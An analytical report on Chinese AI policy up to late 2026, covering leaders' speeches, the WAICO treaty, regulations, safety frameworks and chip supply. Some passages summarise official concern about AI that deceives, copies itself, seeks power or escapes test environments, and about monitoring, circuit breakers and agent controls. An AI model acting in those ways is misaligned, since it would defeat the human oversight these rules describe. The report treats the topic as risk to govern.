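Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang linked AI safety to speed at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, while answering a question from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. He began by describing AI as a revolutionary change rather than a gradual one, according to Geopolitechs' transcript. He compared AI to a car on a fast road, whose driver "can't confidently press the accelerator" without control of the brakes (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*). He also said AI could turn out to be Ali Baba's cave, full of treasure, or Pandora's box.

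Taken literally, Ding's comparison is an argument for restraint, because a driver whose brakes don't work should slow down until they do. But the brakes in his example are there to let the driver go faster, so an official could quote him to justify spending more on safety research while also asking for more chips. He didn't explain what the driver should do if another car was pulling ahead and nobody had built reliable brakes yet, which is roughly the choice China would face if the United States accelerated.

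Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, began with questions for the audience, including how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure security when algorithms help to make decisions. He then offered four observations:

1. Countries should encourage open source and sharing, and use AI to improve old industries and build new ones.
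2. They should take AI's risks seriously and keep it secure and controllable.
3. AI should not erode the diversity of the world's civilisations and cultures.
4. Governments should coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, recognise the UN's role and help developing countries build up their abilities.

Under the second observation, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". He had given the Politburo nearly the same list in April 2025. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* interprets this as aimed mainly at American chip controls, which is plausible, though Xi named no country.

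Near the end, Xi said AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". He also asked for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had raised loss of control at the Politburo's January 2026 session, but about future technologies in general.

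Arcesati also noticed that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as how people use them. But she didn't think the speech made clear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech had treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power.

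Xi used a metaphor similar to Ding's car to describe China's own policy. He wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability, but he did not say under what circumstances China would restrain AI development.

His promises to other countries were specific but inexpensive. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would also set up AI application centres with six regional and international groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings.

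### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the organisation, WAICO, on the day he announced the Action Plan. No government had publicly said it would join until the signing ceremony in Shanghai almost a year later, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the treaty, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Serbia.

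Eight more countries signed at the end of July. EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* lists them as Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. The total has since reached 38.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and the countries of the European Union are not among them. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities of their own. WAICO therefore can't limit an American acceleration, and the only companies near the frontier that its members could regulate are Chinese.

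According to SESEC's summary of the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC describes three priorities for the organisation:

- It will help developing countries gain access to AI through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- It will match countries that need AI applications with those that can supply them, and encourage joint open-source projects.
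- It will support the UN's work on digital cooperation and sustainable development.

SESEC's summary mentions no power to inspect laboratories, punish members or cap training. It may leave out important clauses, but Beijing would probably have said so publicly if it had persuaded 37 other governments to accept inspections.

The agreement's stated aim is AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi had used the same three adjectives at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, about fifteen months before they appeared in the treaty.

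WAICO also differs from what China suggested in its 2023 Initiative, which supported talks within the UN about an institution "to govern AI". WAICO is an independent organisation outside the UN, and the work SESEC describes is mostly cooperation and training. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, nonetheless attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative and said a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

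China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, which described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Moscow accepted the agreement through a government decree that took effect on 26 November. It gives the same date for the agreement, but may have confused the two.

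### The case that China's concern about risk is sincere

The best evidence that Xi is sincere is that he makes similar points to foreigners and to his own officials. If he talked about human control only to impress other governments, he would have little reason to order the Politburo to build early warning and emergency systems.

Chinese leaders also have more reason to worry than they did a few years ago. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that when Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, she sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She points to the prominence of risk in Xi's Shanghai speech and to a speech a few days earlier in which he gave AI safety more attention than before.

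Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. If she is right, Beijing will be burdening its own industry, which would be better evidence than anything Xi told foreign guests. Lu is more cautious. She notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, and she leaves open whether China will do what it says.

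Chinese leaders could be sincerely concerned about risk without being concerned about superintelligence. Chinese officials also use "control" to mean a secure domestic supply, and Arcesati points out that it can mean political control or cybersecurity. A leader who worried mostly about those things could make all these proposals sincerely and still be willing to race.

### The case that China wants influence and access

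Sceptics can point to how Beijing describes WAICO. In June 2026 CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international service, presented the planned organisation as an answer to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide. Xi made almost the same argument in Shanghai. His new promises there covered training, applications and weather forecasts, but not testing frontier models.

Schaefer sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She thinks the offer appeals to governments that can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and she wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she believed in this one. Nine countries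 have joined since the ceremony, none of them a major Western power.

American technology is also getting harder to obtain for reasons other than price. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 the United States put export controls on two new Anthropic models, extending a policy that had concentrated on chips and the equipment to make them. The newspaper describes WAICO as a counterweight to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Each new American restriction makes China's offer of open models more useful to the affected countries.

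Beijing's commitment to equality among countries also has limits. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, ethnic minority languages and traditional Chinese characters. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, even though Xi often praises cultural diversity.

China's opposition to export controls is weak evidence that its stated worries about losing control of AI models are insincere. A government that feared AI and also believed that America was treating it unfairly would probably complain about both.

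### Why both explanations can be true

Both explanations could be true. Chinese leaders could fear losing control of AI and also want foreign governments to use Chinese models and adopt rules written in Shanghai. They could see influence as a way to reduce risk, since countries that adopt Chinese standards would also adopt Chinese safety tests. Lu argues that China needs to engage with shared concerns about safety to be a credible leader, so the desire for influence may push Beijing to take safety more seriously.

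Most of the proposals so far serve both safety and influence, so they do little to settle the dispute. China's position on open source is more informative, because there the two aims can conflict. Schaefer notes that publishing models becomes more dangerous as they grow more powerful, while the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. In July 2026, Xi backed open source.

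That choice may not last, as Arcesati cites media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models. The motive could be fear of leaking know-how as much as fear of accidents. It would be much stronger evidence of sincere concern if Beijing blocked a company from releasing a model both at home and abroad because the model had failed a safety test, since China would lose users and gain no advantage over the United States.

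These mixed motives would also affect any deal made while the United States was accelerating AI development. The 2023 Initiative and Xi's Shanghai speech both combine requests for safety with complaints about technology restrictions. If Washington asked China to slow development of its strongest models, Beijing would therefore probably ask for easier access to chips in return. American officials would find that hard to accept, because the chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up if the deal broke down.

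## What Chinese law and safety standards require of AI developers

If Beijing and Washington agreed to slow development of their strongest models, Chinese officials would need a way to make their own laboratories comply. China regulates AI in detail, but most of its binding rules apply only when a company offers a service to the public. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house has far fewer duties. This gap would matter if American AI development accelerated, because laboratories use the models that speed up research internally, often before any customer can use them.

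| Instrument | Binding? | Could officials use it to slow or stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | No, but they can block or suspend a public service |
| Science ethics review (2023) | Yes | Possibly, because a review can come before the research |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Yes | Its AI article sets no limit on developers |
| Rules on human-like AI (2026) | Yes | No, they cover services such as companion chatbots |
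| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | No | No, but regulators can turn its advice into binding standards |
| Company safety commitments (2024) | No | Only if the company itself decides to stop |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025 and 2026) | No | It recommends restrictions on development beyond a red line |

### Rules for services and products

The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the generative AI measures on 13 July 2023, according to China Briefing's *How to Interpret China's First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures*. Zou and Zhang, two scholars of law and communication, write that the measures deal with public-facing services, particularly the safety of information content. Companies and research institutes are exempt if they develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Officials can therefore use the measures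 to delay a chatbot's public release, but not to stop a company from training the underlying model.

A service that might sway public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. Regulators test the model before the public can use it, so registration works much like a licence. Providers had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

The tests show that regulators worry most about what models say. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them out in February 2024. Developers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". In a random sample, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. In the same document, TC260 told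 developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no test for these abilities, so a model of any strength can pass if its answers are acceptable.

Rules on ethics review, in force since December 2023, apply more directly to research. They require outside experts to check certain projects, including algorithms that could mobilise the public and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. A review could stop such a project before it began. But institutions run their own ethics committees, and a general-purpose model doesn't clearly fall into either category.

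The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 with new provisions on AI, as Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* reports. In the law's AI article, the state promises to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Other parts of the law let regulators suspend a company's business, so they could punish a laboratory for poor network security, but not for building too capable a model.

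The rules on human-like AI that took effect in July 2026 concern emotional dependence and other harms to users. In its December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring companion chatbots to remind people to take a break after two hours, and staff to take over when a user talked about suicide. It also proposed requiring a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. Because that threshold is based on popularity, it would not trigger an assessment of a dangerous model used by only fifty researchers.

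A policy on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, deals more directly with loss of control. The Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued it in May 2026 and named "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials are also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents. If it covers agents that companies use for their own research, it will be China's first binding safety rule for the kind of automation that could accelerate AI development.

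### The missing AI law

A general AI law could give regulators power over training, but China doesn't have one yet. The cabinet listed a draft for preparation in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that the legislature's leaders promised only further research on AI legislation in March 2026. In its plan that May, the cabinet promised faster work on a comprehensive law, but the 14 bills due for submission include no AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

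On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, again promised to speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also wanted laws to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, but didn't mention capping computing power. He wanted safety standards to cover the whole life of an AI system.

Beijing may have reasons other than indifference to safety for delaying a general AI law. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, a commentary published on Mondaq, defends China's practice of regulating particular uses first and writing a general law once courts and local governments have gained experience. This makes sense for medical software or deepfakes, where mistakes are mostly small and regulators can learn from them, but less so for loss of control, where the first serious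 mistake might do great harm. The commentary also recommends that lawmakers concentrate for now on removing barriers to AI development, so a general law might speed up the industry as much as restrain it.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official thinking about dangerous AI is in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, which TC260 published in September 2024 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The framework is non-binding guidance, as the law firm Haynes Boone notes in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

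In this first version, TC260 warned that AI might one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. It was also concerned that AI could help people without expertise make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It advised organisations using AI in critical fields not to rely on it completely, and to be able to switch quickly to human staff or older systems after an accident. This advice would help a power company whose AI failed, but it doesn't cover when a laboratory should stop training.

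TC260 wrote version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency centre, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and released it in September 2025. Xi had asked for early warning and emergency response that April. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the new version gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. The drafters added preventing loss of control to their basic principles and recommended circuit breakers so that people could intervene in extreme situations. They didn't define an extreme situation or say who would decide that one had begun.

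Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. They found growing concern about loss of control and about the abuse of open-source models. On that reading, the document is limited evidence of how China would act in a crisis, since neither the experts nor the advisers would make the decision.

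Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Its drafters included research institutes, companies and bodies attached to the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI already showed a tendency to accelerate itself, with models that learn and improve themselves recursively. It called for vigilance in case the speed and direction of this progress exceed what people can foresee and control. This is more direct than anything Xi has said in his published speeches to the Party, and it nearly describes the American acceleration that Beijing might have to respond to.

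One page later, TC260 called promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and made preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance.

The drafters also defined safety risks broadly. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, a Korean commentary, notes that they listed foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because these can cut off supplies. A Chinese laboratory could therefore present a crash programme in domestic chips as a safety measure. The commentary compares the new rules for agents to personnel management. Each agent gets an identity and as few permissions as possible, a person approves its high-risk actions, and its credentials end when it is taken out of service.

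None of this binds companies directly, but it can lead to rules that do. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, which then shape industry rules and company practice. The mandatory agent standard would fit this pattern. The best place to look for restraint is therefore the standards that follow version 3.0, especially any that limit a model because of what it can do.

### Company promises and red lines

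In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with links to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier safety. But they did not name any dangerous AI capability that would require them to stop.

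Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had gone further at a summit in Seoul that May. Along with leading American companies, it promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below agreed thresholds. The promise applies to training, though the company would set its own thresholds and no government would enforce them.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has since proposed thresholds in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The laboratory is state-backed and belongs to CnAISDA, the network that represents China among AI safety institutes. The framework's red lines mark outcomes that nobody should accept, and its yellow lines give early warning that a model is getting close to one. The idea appeared in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposed basic testing for models below the yellow line and much stricter checks for those above it.

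A model in the green zone can go into use with ordinary precautions. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and authorisation, and a red-zone model calls for measures such as restricting its development or deployment. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, among other dangers. Of the Chinese texts described here, this one comes closest to a plan for stopping a frontier model because of its abilities.

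The laboratory tested models against these lines and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none had crossed a red line in any of seven risk areas. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none had reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research. The yellow line for uncontrolled AI research is the closest thing China has to a warning threshold for automated AI research. But the tests date from July 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in February 2026 and again covered uncontrolled AI research, as well as self-replication.

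Z.AI and Concordia AI then adapted the method to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, judge a release by four things:

- the settings in which people will use the model
- the people or faults that could cause harm
- the harmful tasks the model makes possible
- society's ability to withstand the damage

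A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. Because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, Tse and colleagues want developers to retrain their own model for harmful tasks before release and judge it by the most dangerous version they can make. An open model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it.

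If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its release. Tse and colleagues give a milder example from Z.AI. In August 2026 the company let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first because it could be used for harm as well as good, and published the full weights only after safety checks. Z.AI gave up some time and publicity, so this is better evidence than a promise. But delaying the release of a finished model shows little about whether the company would stop training a stronger one.

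### What is known about compliance

Companies have strong reasons to follow the content rules because regulators can keep their products off the Chinese market. Regulators also enforce the rules publicly. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the Cyberspace Administration reported action against more than 3,500 AI products and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. These figures indicate how active officials were, but they don't measure what share of companies broke the rules.

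Officials admit to weaknesses in testing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre said there was an urgent need for regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Another expert described a system that combines companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. He also praised regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) for giving innovators room to make mistakes.

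The record on voluntary promises is weaker. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after the Chinese commitments, with a technical report that contained little about safety. It published safety tests that September, in a revised paper in *Nature*. Z.AI had promised in Seoul to publish a frontier safety policy by February 2025. Later that year, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Z.AI an F in its safety index. The index rewards public disclosure, so it may miss work that Chinese companies share only with regulators.

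### Could Beijing stop a laboratory?

The campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence that it could. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. They fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. In July 2021 they had the ride-hailing company Didi removed from app stores days after it listed in New York, and the government banned private tutoring companies from making a profit on core school subjects. Investors lost enormous sums, and the companies could do little to resist.

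Beijing didn't need an AI law for any of this. To stop a large training run, officials could probably start by calling the company's founder, then use data-security powers, a state-owned cloud provider or the electricity supply. Finding a run that a company wanted to hide would be harder. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models, though only a few companies have the compute to train at the frontier.

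The campaign is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would want to stop a laboratory while American AI was advancing. Closing tutoring companies gave no rival a military or scientific advantage, and some officials probably hoped that money and engineers would move into chips and other strategic industries. The leadership also softened its approach in 2022, when the economy was weak. A halt to frontier AI would hurt an industry that Xi wants to strengthen, and Americans might gain from every month the halt lasted.

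The drafting of the 2023 generative AI measures is a closer comparison, because Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months if users reported illegal output. Companies and legal scholars objected that some of the demands were unworkable. In the final text, the agencies asked only for "effective measures" to improve the data. They dropped the retraining deadline and the draft's specific fines, exempted research that offered no service to the public, and added promises to support innovation. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* points out that the agencies also labelled the measures "interim".

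Worry about falling behind was probably one reason for these changes, but Beijing had good reason to revise the draft even without a foreign rival, because no developer could have guaranteed accurate data. It kept the controls it cared about most. Chinese companies still had to filter political content and pass an assessment before launch, while American competitors did not. Beijing will evidently accept some disadvantage when it sees a threat to the Party's control of information.

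Whether China would accept a larger disadvantage to prevent loss of control depends on whether its leaders see that danger as equally serious. Concern may be growing. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. But CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Companies may also press for faster development. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers may need to move faster.

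## What China spends and builds: chips, compute and applications

How fast Chinese developers can move depends largely on money and chips, and their American rivals have far more of both. Beijing is spending to close the gap, but in 2025 and 2026 it also discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying chips they wanted from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Both policies involve sacrifices, so they are better evidence of China's priorities than most speeches.

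### State targets and company money

The State Council set China's long-term AI goals in July 2017, the year after a program from Google's DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players. Its New Generation AI Development Plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Later programmes added money and more specific targets.

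| Date | Programme | Goal or size |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan |
| May 2024 | Third phase of the national chip fund | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry |
| 2025 | National venture capital guidance fund | About $138 billion for new technologies, including robots |
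| August 2025 | AI Plus | Bring AI devices and agents into more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Take "extraordinary measures" to break through foreign controls, above all on chips |

Only the 2017 plan sets a date for leading the world, and none of these programmes sets one for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, so officials could meet them with models a year behind American ones. It's also unclear how anyone would check the percentages.

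The state also builds computing capacity. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, describes a state-directed campaign to dominate AI worldwide. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres. The report counts more than 750 exaflops of projected capacity (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), compared with an official goal of 105 for 2025. But provinces announce more centres than they finish, and some finished ones have stood partly idle, so these figures are better evidence of ambition than of usable compute.

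Companies pay for most frontier models. Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings specialist, told a US House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 and have since raised that figure.

Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of the average for the four American companies. But from July to September 2026 it invested 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, Associated Press, 2026). At that rate it would spend about $30 billion a year, still less than a fifth of the American average.

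### The gap in models and in compute

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, then measures how long Chinese models took to match the best American one. In April, Kyle Chan used benchmark comparisons by the company Artificial Analysis to put the lag at "several months or more". The gap between open and closed models may have narrowed in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

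Both methods compare models that outsiders can test, so they miss anything an American laboratory keeps for its own use. A lag measured in months can also mislead if progress speeds up. China could stay seven months behind while the difference in ability doubled, because American models would improve much more in each seven months.

The compute gap is wider. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and estimated access to Western cloud services. His total was about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch estimates about 20 million for the whole world, so China has access to roughly an eighth.

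A colleague then tackled the same question by estimating how much compute China's AI workloads need, and got 2.8 million. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand. But the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and the colleague warned in ChinaTalk's follow-up that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

Much of this compute is outside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips located in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that such remote access would supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Smuggled chips would supply another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump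 summit* (2026).

China is also making more chips of its own. According to figures from the research firm IDC that Kyle Chan cites, domestic chips took 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90%. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds together into larger systems, which use more electricity for the same work.

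The main obstacle is manufacturing. American-led export controls stop Chinese factories from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The factories have to use older machines several times on the same layer, so more chips come out faulty and each good one costs more. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an advanced machine, but Kyle Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

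### The Nvidia chips that Beijing turned away

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied with the rules, including the H20. In 2025 the Trump administration banned H20 sales to China and then allowed them again, but from about August the Chinese government in effect blocked them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

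Beijing went further that autumn, telling new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Meanwhile, the White House was refusing to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a newer chip that companies could use to train large models.

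The H20 was fairly easy to refuse because it was a weak chip. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which was about six times as powerful as the H20. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told their agents that Nvidia's H200 chip could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted* quotes a source who called this "basically a ban for now".

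Beijing eased the ban in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Washington had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the hardware outside the mainland, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports* (2026).

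The H200 has about the same raw computing speed as the H100, with more memory, so these numbers are comparable to ChinaTalk's estimate. Two million H200s would have increased China's compute by roughly three quarters, and Nvidia's existing stock would have increased it by a quarter. The 20,000 chips known to have arrived by August increased it by less than 1%.

### Independence or speed

Beijing did not tell the companies why, and analysts have suggested several reasons. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) concluded that protecting domestic chipmakers had taken priority over AI developers' easy access to American processors. That is plausible, because Huawei needs sales to fund better chips, and Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's when they can get them. Officials had also considered a quota requiring H200 buyers to buy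 Chinese chips too.

Bargaining was probably not the main motive for China's curbs on buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group said in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips* that Beijing was looking for bigger concessions on American technology controls before Trump visited China. But the curbs outlasted his visit that spring, and the later exceptions were small.

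Security was probably a third motive. In early January, Beijing was reportedly planning to let private companies buy the H200 but bar the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure from doing so. A government that wanted the quickest route to military AI might have given the barred groups priority.

The policy may have slowed Chinese laboratories, but it isn't evidence of restraint. None of the reports suggests that Beijing rejected the chips because it thought more powerful models would be dangerous.

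It does suggest that Beijing was in less of a hurry than the most worried Americans assume. If Xi had believed in January 2026 that the first country to automate AI research would gain a permanent advantage within two or three years, he would have had good reason to take every H200 he could get and worry about Huawei later. He accepted slower progress in return for a stronger chip industry, whose benefits would come over many years.

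But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because the biggest companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. Beijing kept foreign chips out of the home market, where they would compete with Huawei's, but tolerated their use in Malaysia. For a while, China could protect its chip industry while its laboratories still progressed reasonably fast.

Beijing also left itself room to change its policy by never defining which purchases were "necessary". *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who said Beijing eased the ban to relieve a temporary bottleneck in frontier training while domestic chipmakers caught up. Beijing apparently does not want its laboratories to fall too far behind, although 20,000 chips would not have helped them much.

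### The American rules of November 2026

The arrangement became harder to sustain in November 2026. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, resigned a few days later. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules against remote access.

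Overseas data centres now need American approval before they provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese companies. Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences to import the most advanced chips, because the American government thinks traders are diverting them to China. Chinese companies may still rent chips inside the United States, where American agencies can watch them more easily, or use chips overseas for content recommendation. Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

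Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rules would leave everyone in China with less advanced compute and would probably affect when his company could train its next models. He also expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. Investors had already reacted as if they expected both. On 17 November, the day after the rules came out, shares in the model developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6% during trading, while those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose as much as 9%.

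China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A strong option was to resume China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as the ban's suspension was due to expire on 27 November. Yet when Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two sides should keep disagreements from escalating. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing's priority was to stop further controls, which would make sense because China still needs American chips.

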